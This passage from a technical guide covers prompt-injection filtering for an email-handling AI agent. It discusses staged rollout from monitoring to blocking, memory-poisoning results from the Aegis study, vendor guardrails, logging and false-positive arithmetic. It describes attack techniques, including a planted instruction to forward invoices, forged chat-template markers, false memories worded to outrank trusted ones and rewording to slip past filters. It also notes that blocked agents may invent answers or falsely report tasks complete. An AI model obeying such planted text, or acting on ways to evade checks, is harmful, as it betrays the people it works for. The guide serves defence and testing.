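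With this ranking, the model can consider the whole task, unlike a filter that sees only the email. If its context includes the bookkeeper's request for a summary, the model has good reason to report the supplier's planted instruction without obeying it.

A model must still read hostile text in order to rank it, and training only makes it more likely to rank the text correctly. A filter outside the model can withhold the text. Zou and colleagues argue for keeping security checks outside the model's context, because an injection that takes control of the model can defeat a check and the action it protects at the same time. Their own design only partly avoids this problem, because two of its checks use language models.

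The roles are also only a rough guide to where text came from. If the bookkeeper pastes the supplier's email into the chat, the software normally sends the whole message to the model in the user role. The model then has to work out from quotation marks or layout which words are hers. A provenance tag can record which words were pasted if the software captures them separately.

Newer models resist injection much better than older ones. OpenClaw cites a 2026 competition in which people made 272,000 attacks across 41 agent scenarios. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. These figures measure the models' overall resistance, and role training is only one part of that. Even 0.5% is high for an inbox that anyone can write to. If attempts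 succeeded independently at that rate, an attacker who sent 200 would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. OpenClaw also cites success rates above 80% for attackers who adapt to leading defences.

### OpenClaw's boundary markers

Boundary markers show the model where outside text begins and ends. OpenClaw puts them around external content, along with a line that labels the source as external and, in most cases, a longer security notice. It does the same for text it extracts from attached documents, so an uploaded file counts as external even though OpenClaw decodes it on the operator's own machine.

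OpenClaw also removes from the wrapped text special sequences that many models use to mark where a system instruction or a user's turn begins. Some self-hosted model servers treat these sequences as real markers even when they appear inside an email, so an attacker could use them to forge a message from the system. Removing them prevents that forgery, but OpenClaw states that this step doesn't replace allowlists, approvals or sandboxing.

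The markers themselves guarantee even less, because the model can still follow instructions that appear between them. They also put text from a known customer and text from a stranger in the same category, so the operator needs a separate tag to tell the two apart.

OpenClaw also lets operators turn off wrapping for content from Gmail, other automated notifications and scheduled jobs, though these settings are meant only for brief, isolated debugging. Anyone reviewing a deployment should check them, since an operator could turn one on to fix a formatting problem and forget to turn it off.

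### What Aegis screened and what it missed

The study of Aegis is a more direct test of content ranking. Karunanidhi, who works for the company that makes Aegis, published it in August 2026. Aegis screens each new memory in four steps:

1. It checks the text's length, structure and encoding.
2. It looks for personal data, passwords, keys and card numbers.
3. It applies pattern rules for injection.
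4. It asks a language model to classify the text.

The model-based step is optional and runs only when the text's trust level is untrusted or unknown, when other agents will be able to read the memory, or when the pattern rules flagged the text but let it through. If the model is at least 80% confident that the text is an attack, Aegis rejects it. A lower score can add a warning without stopping the text.

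| Steps in use | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts with suspicious words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| 1–4, with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

With all four steps, the false-positive rate was 3.5%, far below the 42.8% of two widely used classifiers on the same harmless texts. The study's abstract reports a false-positive rate of 1.5% alongside the 83.2% detection rate, but the 1.5% is for the first three steps alone.

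All of the detections counted in the 62.0% came from the search for passwords and keys, because many of the test attacks contained text that looked like credentials. The injection rules caught no indirect attacks. The supplier's request to forward invoices contains no password, so it could easily pass the first three steps.

Karunanidhi then tested false statements that contained no instructions. For example, one user had 20 playlists on Spotify, and the planted memory gave the number as 15. For each of 120 questions, the attack added three short false exchanges to the memory, for a total of 360, or about 1.2% of everything stored. The agent's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, and the screening rejected none of the false exchanges.

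Better screening of the wording probably wouldn't have helped. A filter can detect that a sentence gives an order, but it can't detect that 15 is the wrong number of playlists without the user's actual count. An email to the accounts desk that simply states a new bank account number would pose the same problem.

### The default that didn't work

Aegis also ranks memories by trust when the agent searches for them. The false memories all had the untrusted label, so this should have pushed them down the list. Each memory's score is a weighted sum whose two main terms are its similarity to the question and its trust value. An untrusted memory has a trust value of 0, and one from the user's own conversations has 0.7. With weight $w_s$ on similarity and $w_t$ on trust, and other terms equal, the untrusted memory ranks higher when its advantage in similarity is greater than

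$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}$$

Aegis shipped with $w_t = 0.15$ and $w_s = 0.60$, which makes this margin 0.175. The wording of the false memories was copied from the questions, which raised their similarity by 0.32, more than enough to overcome the penalty. Accuracy was 31.7% with the shipped setting and 30.0% without any trust ranking, a difference that could easily be chance ($p = 0.80$). Karunanidhi admits that simple arithmetic would have revealed the problem before release.

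Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 increased the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, well short of the original 85.0%. In a second test, which also labelled a large amount of harmless text untrusted, accuracy rose from 31.7% to 70.0%. That result overstates the benefit of the defence, because none of the harmless untrusted text contained an answer, and removing it made the right memories easier to find.

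A third test showed the drawback of the higher weight. There was no attack, but the memories containing the answers had arrived through an untrusted channel. The ranking excluded all of those memories, so accuracy dropped from 85.8% to 4.2%. The agent mostly said it didn't know, which is better than giving a false answer but still makes the memory useless. At the accounts desk, customers' addresses and suppliers' contact details all come from outside, so the same setting could hide most of what the agent needs to remember.

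Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of search results that untrusted memories can fill, so that they still appear but don't dominate. Nobody has tested this in Aegis, and the limit would have to be tight. In the original attack, false memories ruined the answers while filling only 20% of the results (three of every fifteen), so a 20% limit would have let all of them through.

The study covers one memory system, one search method and an attacker who did not adapt. A more determined attacker would probably do more damage. The margin calculation applies to any system that adds trust and similarity this way, and an operator can do it before relying on a vendor's default.

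### Does a label make anything safer?

A label doesn't make text safe, because the model can obey a planted instruction labeled as a stranger's as readily as an unlabeled one. In the Aegis study, all the false memories had the correct label, and at the shipped setting the label made no measurable difference.

Other controls can use the label to restrict what the text can trigger. For example, the accounts desk could tighten its mail tool's permissions only while a stranger's email is in the context, and require approval for new bank details only when they came from outside. These rules depend on where the text came from, so they still work when the filter misses the attack.

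This reply is convincing for actions but much less so for answers. If a stranger plants a false delivery date and the bookkeeper asks when the goods will arrive, the agent gives her the wrong date, and there is no dangerous tool call to stop. The agent can show that the date came from an unverified email, but she still has to notice this and decide whether to check.

Restrictions based on labels can also stop the agent from doing its job. Nearly every email at the accounts desk comes from outside, so a rule that removed all tools whenever low-trust text was present would stop the agent from replying to almost all of them. The operator should restrict the few actions that would cause serious harm, such as sending files to new recipients, changing payment details and editing allowlists, and allow routine replies.

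Tags are useful even before any of these restrictions apply. If the filter logs the tag with each score, the operator can later count false alarms separately for colleagues' messages, customers' emails and web pages.

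## The stages from logging to blocking

Logging scores and tags doesn't protect the agent by itself. But going straight from monitoring to blocking is risky, because at the rates in the invented mailbox example, a filter would block about six harmless inputs for every attack it stopped. The operator can instead tighten the filter in stages.

### Six stages for a flagged input

| Stage | What happens to a flagged input | What it protects | What the operator can learn |
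|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Nothing, because the text is old | Nothing | Whether the filter copes with the firm's own text |
| Monitoring mode | It reaches the model, and the filter records its verdict | Nothing, unless someone reads the log in time to act | How often the filter flags live traffic, and what the agent does next |
| Warning or tagging | It reaches the model with a warning or a lower trust level | Actions that other controls restrict when they see the tag | Whether the warning changes what the agent and its users do |
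| Removing or holding | The model gets the rest of the text, or gets nothing until a person decides | The agent, from the attacks the filter flags and cuts out or holds | How much review work the filter creates |
| Blocking some traffic | On chosen channels or from chosen senders, it never reaches the model | Those channels, from the attacks the filter flags | How people and the agent react to a block |
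| Blocking all traffic | It never reaches the model on any channel | Every channel, from the attacks the filter flags | Which rare kinds of legitimate text the filter stops |

An offline test runs the filter over text the firm already has, such as the accounts desk's mail from last quarter. It puts nobody at risk and can rule out a bad filter in an afternoon. But a mail archive leaves out much of what the filter will have to screen, unless the firm also saved what the agent's other tools returned.

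The operator can also set up a staging copy of the agent, which handles only test messages. AWS recommends testing rules for its web application firewall, which screens requests to websites, in staging first and then on live traffic without blocking. Rules can block from the start in staging, and AWS's *Validation in staging environment* notes that this shows how they affect test traffic. For an agent, it also shows what happens when a rule blocks a tool result halfway through a job.

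In monitoring mode, the filter scores the supplier's email 0.91 and logs a flag, but the model still reads the planted instruction. If the agent forwards the invoices, the firm can use the log to help work out what happened, but it can't recall the invoices.

The warning stage is the first that changes what the agent sees. The filter can add a note for the model or lower the text's trust level. Lowering the trust level is more useful because other controls can act on it. A note works only if the model follows it, and it may also make the model so cautious that it doesn't answer a customer's harmless question.

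Removing means cutting out the suspect part and passing on the rest. With the supplier's email, the model would receive the question about the invoice but not the instruction to forward files. The filter has to locate the suspect part, which a classifier that gives one score to a whole email can't do. Scoring each paragraph separately would help, but false alarms would add up across paragraphs as they do across the steps of a task. An attacker can also spread an instruction over several paragraphs that each look innocent.

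TrueFoundry's *Prompt Injection Defense at the Gateway* favors blocking clear attacks and sending doubtful cases to a person, rather than rewriting requests. It argues that a cut in the wrong place leaves a compromised request that now looks clean. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, software that sits between applications and language models. The argument seems right for injection, but cutting out a card number works well because the filter can detect exactly where the number starts and ends.

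Holding avoids that problem but needs staff to review the held inputs. If the 10,020 inputs in the invented table were one week's traffic, staff would have to read 116 held inputs, 100 of them harmless. The agent also needs a short placeholder to show that an email is awaiting review, so that it can carry on with the others.

Blocking some traffic means the filter stops flagged text on certain channels or from certain senders and stays at an earlier stage elsewhere. The accounts desk could block flagged mail from strangers while only monitoring the staff chat. The response can also depend on the score. For example, the filter might block text that scores 0.95 or higher and hold text that scores between 0.80 and 0.95.

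Extending blocking to every channel isn't necessarily the right final stage. The finance manager's own messages may carry so little risk that even rare false alarms do more harm than the filter prevents. Blocking also removes a source of evidence, because the operator no longer sees what the agent would have done with the blocked text.

### How products implement the stages

Amazon's Bedrock service has had a detect mode since April 2025, when AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025) introduced it as a way to preview what a policy would do. According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a developer configuring a guardrail, Amazon's name for a set of filters, can set the action to block, mask or detect separately for inputs and the model's answers.

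AWS illustrates detect mode with a violence filter set to HIGH strength. The record shows that the filter detected violence with LOW confidence and that the action was NONE. HIGH strength makes the filter strict, so it would block even this LOW-confidence detection if its action were set to block. A developer who finds the text harmless can lower the strength, rerun the check, and switch the action to block once the results look right.

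AWS guardrails can mask only sensitive information, replacing a name or email address, for example, with a label. Content filters check for prompt attacks, so a guardrail can block or report an injection but can't remove it from an email.

The detect-only service that Amazon added in June 2026 returns scores and leaves every stage after monitoring to the developer. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that an application can call the service before a prompt goes to the model, before a tool runs or after a tool returns a result. This suits agents because each step can have its own threshold.

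It also makes the deployment harder to review. Amazon's service is "detect-only", but an application built on it may block everything that scores above 0.5 or ignore the scores completely, and a reviewer can only tell which by reading the application's code. AWS advertises that developers have no guardrail versions to manage, since each request lists the checks to run. The operator therefore has to record which checks and thresholds were in force, or earlier scores will be hard to interpret.

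Bordeau, Mola and George, in *Protect agentic AI applications with Datadog AI Guard*, recommend starting in monitor-only mode to review false positives, then turning on blocking by service and environment. Operators can also block a particular tool, even for calls the filter classifies as safe. The log viewer separates interactions that AI Guard flagged as unsafe from those it blocked, a distinction worth copying. Because blocking is set by service and not by sender, a firm that wants to block flagged mail from strangers but only monitor flagged mail from its staff would probably have to handle the two through separate services.

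TrueFoundry has three enforcement settings:

- Audit records violations and lets them through. TrueFoundry says plainly that this provides no defence.
- Enforce But Ignore On Error blocks violations, but lets traffic through if the filter itself breaks.
- Enforce blocks violations and also stops traffic if the filter breaks.

The second and third settings treat a flagged input identically, so there are effectively only two stages for handling attacks. A separate setting controls whether the filter may rewrite text. The operator creates three copies of the same detector, one for each setting, and changes a route's stage by moving it from one copy to the next.

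TrueFoundry's sample plan uses Audit for two weeks, then makes the second setting the default from week three and reserves full enforcement for regulated routes. The plan includes no evidence that two weeks is long enough. On a quiet route with 40 harmless inputs a week, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would have about a 45% chance of raising no false alarms in that time, so a team could learn very little about the false-positive rate from a clean log.

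When TrueFoundry's gateway blocks a user's message, the model may already have read some of it. The gateway checks the message while the model is working on it, and if the check fails, it cancels the work and no answer is delivered. For tool results, the gateway finishes the check before the model reads them.

| Stage | Bedrock guardrail | Bedrock detect-only service | Datadog AI Guard | TrueFoundry |
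|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Detect | Application logs the score | Monitor-only mode | Audit |
| Removing | Mask, for sensitive information only | Application's own code | Not described | Mutate, a rewriting mode |
| Holding | Not described | Application's own code | Not described | Recommended for doubtful cases |
| Blocking | Block | Application's own code | By service and environment | Both Enforce settings |

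None of the vendors' descriptions reports how many attacks its stages stopped or how much legitimate work they interrupted. The descriptions show that an operator can buy a filter that switches between these settings, but they don't prove that a filter is ready to move from one setting to the next.

### Firewalls, email and web pages

Staged blocking is much older than language model agents, and the older systems come with more detailed instructions.

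The web application firewall is the tool most similar to an injection filter, because it looks for suspicious patterns in text that strangers send. The AWS firewall has a count mode, in which a rule records the requests it matches without blocking them. AWS advises operators to study the matches, write exceptions for legitimate traffic and then switch rules to blocking one at a time, starting with the rule that has the fewest matches and the lowest risk of false positives. It recommends watching each rule for 24 to 72 hours before switching the next, and returning a rule to count mode if it blocks legitimate traffic. It also recommends monitoring for at least two weeks after the last change.

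Flag counts from monitoring mode can overstate how often blocking would interrupt an agent's tasks. AWS warns that count mode usually produces more matches than blocking would, because a rule that only counts doesn't end the inspection, and later rules can match the same request. Similarly, if a filter flags the first tool result in an agent's task, monitoring mode lets the task continue, and three later results may also raise flags. Blocking mode might have stopped the task at the first flag, so the four flags would mean one interrupted task. The operator should therefore count the tasks with at least one flag as well as the flags themselves.

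Email offers the best-documented path from watching to blocking. DMARC, which the accounts desk uses to check the domain in a customer's address, also lets the owner of a domain publish a policy for mail that fails the check. *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026) announced a new version of the standard in May. In it, Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, define three policies:

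- With `none`, the owner expresses no preference about failing mail, and can collect reports on it.
- With `quarantine`, the owner considers failing mail suspicious, and receivers that honour the policy keep it out of the inbox.
- With `reject`, the owner considers the failure a clear sign that the use of the domain is invalid.

Herr and Levine advise against `reject` for domains whose users post to mailing lists. They say a domain that wants it anyway should first spend at least a month on `none` and then as long on `quarantine`, comparing what happened to its mail. They also note that an owner may need many months of reports to know that all of its legitimate mail passes. The accounts desk has a similar reason to wait longer than a firewall operator, because its traffic changes at the end of each month, when statements and payment reminders go out, and a two-week trial could miss that change.

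The standard includes a test flag that applies the policy one level below the published one, so `reject` with the flag on works as `quarantine`. An older option, which the new standard drops, applied a policy to a chosen percentage of failing mail. Verkh's *RFC 9989*, a guide to the changes, quotes the reason that receivers usually applied the percentage accurately only at 0 or 100. This happened because thousands of independent mail systems each had to apply it. A firm that runs its own filter can apply a percentage accurately, but it should choose whole tasks or senders at random, because choosing individual messages might give the agent only half of a conversation.

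Web browsers follow a site's content security policy, which lists what its pages may load or run (W3C, *Content Security Policy Level 3*, 2021). A site can also send the policy in report-only form, so that the browser reports violations without stopping them. CentralCSP's *Report-Only*, documentation from a company that sells policy tools, describes how a site can enforce a trusted policy while testing a stricter one in report-only form. An agent's operator can similarly block inputs that match a few dependable pattern rules while only logging what the classifier flags.

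MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*, part of a widely used reference for web developers, warns that a report-only policy has no effect unless the site says where to send the reports. Likewise, a filter in monitoring mode is useless if nobody reads its log.

### What carries over to an injection filter

Operators can follow the same basic procedure as with the older systems: watch live traffic before blocking, change one thing at a time, and keep a quick way to roll back. However, a trial without problems provides much less assurance here than it does for the older systems.

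DMARC checks a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the text of a message. When a legitimate message fails, someone can usually find and fix the cause, such as a forgotten server. Herr and Levine require owners to make these fixes before enforcing a policy. After that, the same kind of mail keeps passing until someone changes the setup.

An injection filter makes a statistical guess, based on wording, about whether an email is an attack. If it gives a harmless customer email a score of 0.85, the customer can't fix the problem by adding a missing signature, as a sender can with DMARC. The operator can raise the threshold, which lets more attacks through, or exempt the customer, which also exempts anyone who breaks into her mailbox. Next month's emails will also have different wording, so a month without false alarms is weaker evidence for an injection filter than for DMARC.

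Rewording a message doesn't help an attacker forge a domain that has a sound DMARC setup, but it is the obvious way to try to get past an injection filter. Blocking can therefore stop only the attacks that the filter recognises, however long the trial lasted.

Even with a fixed rule, Herr and Levine forbid receivers to reject a message solely because the sender's policy is `reject`. Receivers must consider other evidence, such as past sending patterns, and without it must treat the message as if the policy were `quarantine`. If a check that can verify a cryptographic signature shouldn't decide alone, an input filter's score of 0.81 probably shouldn't either. For the filter, other evidence can come from the trust level, the tools available and a person's review.

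Herr and Levine acknowledge that few receivers follow this advice. Forwarded mail still bounces because of `reject` policies, and mailing list software has included workarounds for a decade. This suggests that when an overly strict filter causes trouble, people may adapt their habits to it instead of fixing it.

### The monitoring record

The value of monitoring depends on what the log contains. An operator can see from a count of flags that the filter is active, but judging whether a flag was right and what blocking would have prevented requires the flagged text and its circumstances. The log entries below are invented examples for the supplier's email.

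| Field | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Input, or a hash of it | Full text | Lets a person judge the flag and lets a new filter score the same text |
| Channel and source | Accounts inbox, through the mail tool | Separates false alarms in email from those in chat |
| Trust level | Stranger | Shows which senders a block would affect |
| Score and threshold | 0.91 against 0.80 | Lets the operator work out what another threshold would have done |
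| Rule matched | None; the classifier raised the flag | Identifies a single bad rule |
| Filter version | Classifier 1.4, rules of 3 October | Prevents mixing results from different filters |
| Action taken | Passed, in monitoring mode | Separates what the filter would have stopped from what it did stop |
| Tools available | Read inbox, reply in existing threads | Shows how much harm an attack could have done |
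| Agent's next action | Replied to the supplier and attached nothing | Shows whether the agent obeyed |

The sample browser report in MDN's *Content Security Policy Report Only* also has a field for the action taken. The field is called "disposition", and its value, "report", shows that the policy was only reporting. Without such a field, someone reading the agent's log later might assume that the filter stopped the supplier's email.

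The agent's next action needs some interpretation. A flag on a planted instruction is still correct if the model resisted the attack. If the agent did something odd, an earlier message may have been the cause. An instruction can also take effect several steps later, so the record should include a task number that links each input to all the agent's later actions in that task.

An agent's actions can also reveal attacks that the filter missed. *How AI security platforms detect prompt injection at runtime*, from Arcjet, another vendor, gives the example of an agent that is asked for a summary and sends an email. That action is suspicious regardless of the input's wording. To find such cases, the operator has to log inputs that passed the filter, or at least a random sample of them. The operator also needs these inputs to test a lower threshold, which might flag some of them.

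Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, propose logging further fields. For retrieved documents, they would log which ones the search returned, their order, where each came from and how recently it changed, plus a hash of each excerpt to reveal tampering. For tool results, they would log data types and text lengths, so that someone can investigate if, for example, a delivery-status field that normally holds one word contains a paragraph. They would also log where outside text sits in the prompt, because they expect models to follow instructions more readily near the end of the prompt. The paper argues for monitoring but doesn't test how many attacks these fields would expose, so a small firm can reasonably begin with the nine fields in the table.

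### Privacy and retention

A full monitoring record is a second copy of the firm's mail, including customers' addresses, bank details and sometimes passwords. The people who review it may have had no reason to read the original mail.

Email reporting has run into problems because nobody settled this in advance. DMARC's summary reports list the sources of failing mail, and its failure reports can include content from individual messages. Herr and Levine report that most receivers refuse to send failure reports because of privacy concerns. Receivers that do send them may redact so much that the reports are no longer useful. Even summary reports can reveal sensitive business information when the organisation is small.

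Storing a hash instead of the text protects privacy better but removes most of the log's usefulness. Reviewers can tell from hashes that the same text arrived twice, but not whether it was an attack, and changing one character produces a different hash. Anyone who gets the log can also sometimes recover short messages by hashing likely phrases and looking for matches. A keyed hash, computed with a secret stored elsewhere, prevents this.

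Redaction can also make later filter tests unreliable. Many of the attacks that Aegis caught contained text that looked like passwords or keys. If the operator removes such strings from the log and later runs a new filter over it, the filter may miss attacks it would have caught in live traffic. The live filter should score the original text before redaction, and the operator should mark redacted entries so that nobody treats them as a fair test.

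A sensible compromise is to keep some parts of the log longer than others. The accounts desk might keep the full text of flagged inputs and a small sample of the rest for 30 days, and let only two named reviewers read it. It might keep the scores and other fields for a year. Thirty days is long enough to investigate most false alarms, although legal duties may require a shorter or longer period. Confirmed attacks and typical false alarms can go into a permanent test set after someone removes personal details.

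The text may also leave the firm before it reaches any log. Arcjet sends text to its own servers to check for injection but runs its check for sensitive information inside the customer's application. It advises buyers to ask, for each check, where the text goes and what the vendor keeps.

The agent should not be able to edit the log, and preferably not read it either, because the flagged inputs stored there include attacks. If the firm asks another agent to summarise the week's flags, the supplier's instruction reaches a second model, now in an internal file that looks trustworthy.

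### Monitor first, or block at once?

Monitoring first makes sense because a firm can't know a filter's false-positive rate on its own traffic until the filter has run there. Judging by Liu's replay of AgentDojo tasks, a firm with similar tasks would have stopped more than half of its agent's harmless work if it had set PIGuard to block from the first day at the default threshold. Arcjet argues that a trial mode matters more for injection filters than for most security controls, because a false alarm interrupts a legitimate user's conversation.

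The argument against monitoring is that it stops nothing. HackerOne, a security company, warns that an application may remain open to an attack even after a counting rule has recognised it. AWS's *Testing and tuning* also notes that switching a blocking rule to count mode exposes a site to attacks the rule used to stop. If the accounts desk already has a filter that blocks, it should leave that filter on and run the replacement beside it as a shadow deployment.

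A rough calculation helps to compare the two. Over some period, let $n$ be the number of harmless inputs and $a$ the number of attacks. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, as before. Let $s$ be the share of attacks that succeed when the model reads them, $H$ the average loss from a successful attack, and $c$ the average cost of a wrongly blocked input. Blocking at once is cheaper than monitoring when

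$$a\,d\,s\,H > n\,f\,c$$

The invented mailbox receives 10,000 harmless inputs and 20 attacks, with $d = 0.8$ and $f = 0.01$. If the model obeys one attack in 200, blocking prevents 0.08 successful attacks on average and stops 100 harmless inputs. Blocking is therefore worthwhile if a successful attack costs more than 1,250 times as much as a false alarm. If each false alarm costs $5 of somebody's time, the break-even loss is $6,250, which one payment to a fraudster's account could easily exceed.

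But if the filter flagged 29.5% of harmless inputs, as PIGuard did in Liu's replay, the break-even loss would rise to about $184,000. The decision depends heavily on $f$, which monitoring measures. Even a firm that intends to block immediately should run an offline test, because it can supply a first estimate of $f$ in a day. The formula also uses averages, so a firm that couldn't survive its worst plausible loss should give that loss more weight than the average does.

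The choice is easier if the agent can do little harm during the trial. Monitoring alone is a bad choice for a public channel connected to powerful tools, since anyone can attack it and the only protection is the model's own resistance. Such a channel should start with only approved senders or without the dangerous tools. The accounts inbox has to accept mail from strangers, so the dangerous tools have to be removed. During the trial, the agent could read mail and draft replies for a person to send.

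This protection makes the log less informative, because an agent without a sending tool won't try to send anything, and the record of its next action will show nothing wrong. The operator can fix that with a stand-in tool that records the agent's request and replies that a person must approve it. If the agent then tries to forward the invoices, the attempt appears in the log but the invoices aren't sent.

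Blocking on a few pattern rules from the first day is another reasonable compromise. The operator should still check those rules offline first, since rules that work for invoices may block legitimate messages at an IT help desk.

The plan should also set an end date for monitoring, when someone decides whether to start blocking, replace the filter or remove it. Monitoring causes no complaints, so nobody has an immediate reason to end it, and the filter can be listed as a security measure for years without stopping an attack. CentralCSP describes the same mistake on websites that treat a report-only policy as protection.

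### What monitoring can't show

However long it lasts, monitoring can't show how people and agents react to a block, because it never blocks anything.

Under DMARC, for example, when a receiver rejects a message that came through a mailing list, the list's software can treat the subscriber's address as no longer working and unsubscribe that person. Herr and Levine cite this as a known consequence of rejecting mail on policy alone. A domain owner could study reports under `none` for a year without seeing this problem, because the list software reacts only to actual rejections.

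TrueFoundry warns that an aggressive detector trains its users to work around it. Suppose the filter keeps blocking a customer's emails, so the bookkeeper copies the text into the staff chat, where the software may give it her trust level. If it does, the customer's text is treated as a colleague's message, which is worse than if the filter had let the email through with the right tag. In monitoring mode, she would have had no reason to copy the text.

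Agents can react badly to blocking too. When an email doesn't arrive, an agent may request it repeatedly, look for the same information elsewhere, or report that the task is complete. The wording of the block affects how the agent reacts. Herr and Levine compare two ways for a mail server to refuse a message. If the server rejects it openly, a legitimate sender learns that something is wrong, but the rejection may also help an attacker adjust the next attempt. If the server accepts the message and silently discards it, the sender gets a false result and faults are harder to trace.

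Telling an agent that an input was blocked is usually better than discarding the input silently. If the mail tool returns the inbox without the customer's message, the agent may tell the bookkeeper that the customer never replied. A neutral notice that the filter withheld one email lets the agent report the missing message. The notice shouldn't repeat any of the blocked text or give the filter's score, since the agent might pass either on to the sender.

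Before blocking real traffic, the operator can test how the agent reacts by having a staging agent repeat ordinary tasks while the filter withholds a harmless tool result at random. The operator can then check whether the agent retries, gives up or invents an answer. Staff reactions are harder to test, because people who know they are in a test are more patient than people with real work to finish. Their reactions show up only once the filter blocks some of their real work, which is a good reason to start by blocking a small share of it.

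## Measuring false alarms before blocking

After some weeks in monitoring mode, the accounts desk has a log of scores, flags and trust levels. Before the filter blocks anything, the operator needs to use that log to measure how often it flags harmless text and how many of its flags mark attacks. In the invented mailbox, the filter rarely flagged harmless text, but very few of its flags marked attacks.

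### Precision and the base rate

With detection rate $d$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, a filter that screens $N$ inputs flags $d\,bN$ attacks and $f(1-b)N$ harmless inputs. The precision formula given earlier is the first count divided by the sum of both. If $p$ is precision, dividing the first count by the second gives a more useful version:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{d}{f} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

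The left side is the number of real attacks per false alarm. On the right, $d/f$ describes the filter and $b/(1-b)$ describes the traffic. In the invented mailbox, $d/f$ is 80 and there are 20 attacks for every 10,000 harmless inputs, so the filter flags 0.16 real attacks per false alarm.

Shire and Kim calculated the precision of two classifiers they had trained, using three different mixtures of traffic:

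| Harmless inputs to attacks | DeBERTa-v3-FT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 10 | 89.3% | 81.3% |
| 99 to 1 | 43.1% | 28.4% |
| 999 to 1 | 7.0% | 3.8% |

The table implies a $d/f$ of about 75 for DeBERTa-v3-FT and 39 for DistilBERT in all three mixtures, so precision falls entirely because the mix of traffic changes. When benign inputs outnumber attacks 999 to 1, a filter needs a $d/f$ of 999 for half of its flags to be correct. If it catches 90% of attacks, its false-positive rate has to be about 0.09%.

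*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) argued that a usable filter needs an extremely low false-positive rate, and compared filters at a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the paper's own classifier caught 65.3% of attacks, while PromptGuard, a prominent classifier at the time, caught 9.4%. In the invented mailbox, precision would be about 57% for the paper's classifier and 16% for PromptGuard.

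Jacob and colleagues also treated ordinary chatbot conversations as free of injections, since users are unlikely to attack themselves. They counted every flag on such a conversation as a false alarm. This assumption is reasonable for a company screening private chats but would be wrong for a group room where outsiders can post. Their test also left out tool calls and conversations of more than one turn, so it is weak evidence about false alarms on an agent's tool results.

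### How rare are attacks in practice?

The best public measurement of how common injections are covers web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* searched part of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and confirmed injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. If a filter with a 1% false-positive rate screened the same pages and caught every injection, it would raise about 1,240 false alarms for each page with an injection.

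The survey's keyword search did far better than that. It matched 20,350 pages, and 48% of them contained an injection. The other 10,674 were harmless, which is a false-positive rate of about 0.0009% across all the harmless pages searched. But the search could find only injections that used one of its listed phrases, so the true base rate is probably higher than 8 per million.

The average is also a poor guide to how often a particular agent will encounter injections. All 9,676 pages came from 285 hosts, so an agent could encounter injections constantly or not at all, depending on how often it visits those sites.

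In a study that SC Media dates to April 2026, Google also searched Common Crawl for injections. It didn't publish a base rate but found that most matches from a simple search were harmless, often research papers or articles about prompt injection. Google therefore used pattern matching to find candidates, had its Gemini model classify them, and finished with a human review. The number of injections it classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

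A rise like that changes precision even if the filter stays the same. In the invented mailbox, 32% more attacks would raise precision from about 14% to 17%. An operator who compares two months by precision alone could mistake an increase in attacks for an improvement in the filter. The false-positive rate is safer for that comparison, provided the mix of harmless text hasn't changed much.

Neither study covers private email, so the accounts desk has to estimate its own base rate. It can estimate the total number of attacks by dividing the confirmed attacks among its flags by the filter's detection rate, then divide that total by the number of inputs. If reviewers confirm 16 attacks among the flags from 10,020 inputs and the filter catches 80% of attacks, there were probably about 20.

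### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A filter's false-positive rate varies with the kind of harmless text it checks. DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs in Shire and Kim's main test, 31% of security-related prompts from public collections, and 48% of harmless prompts that the researchers had written to resemble attacks.

These rates don't predict what will happen in a real mailbox unless the operator knows how much of its text is of each kind. If a share $q$ of harmless inputs resembles the public security prompts and the rest resembles the main test, the overall rate is

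$$f = (1-q)\times 1.24\% + q \times 31.4\%$$

With $q$ at 5%, the rate is about 2.7%, more than double the rate on ordinary text. An IT help desk could easily have that much mail about passwords, permissions and system settings. The accounts desk probably has less, though its mail contains many requests to send, change or ignore things.

Instructions in harmless text seem to cause many of the false alarms. Shire and Kim separated out the public prompts with explicit instruction phrasing, such as asking the model to play a role or run a script. DeBERTa-v3-FT flagged 59% of those and 25% of the others.

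Formatting made things worse. The researchers took 333 harmless prompts from their difficult set and changed how each was presented:

- When they placed the prompt inside JSON, a data format that many tools use for their results, the classifier flagged 72%.
- When they surrounded it with padding text, as if it were part of a longer document, the classifier flagged 80%.
- When they put a line resembling a system prompt in front of it, the classifier flagged 92%.

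The prompts were already hard to classify, so an ordinary tool result wouldn't raise nearly as many false alarms. But if an operator tests a filter only on plain email text, the test doesn't cover the JSON output that the filter will receive from the mail tool.

The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier with difficult harmless examples. Shire and Kim added 419 of them, and the false-positive rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the prompts they had written themselves but stayed at 31% on the public prompts. The new examples closely resembled their own prompts, so the classifier seems to have learned little beyond that style of text. A vendor's claim to have fixed false alarms is therefore weak evidence until the operator has tested the new version on mail the vendor has never seen.

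### False alarms per task

The earlier calculation for a 30-input task works for any length. A harmless input passes with probability $1-f$, so if errors are independent, $k$ of them all pass with probability $(1-f)^k$, and the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

| Screened inputs in the task | $f$ = 2% | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
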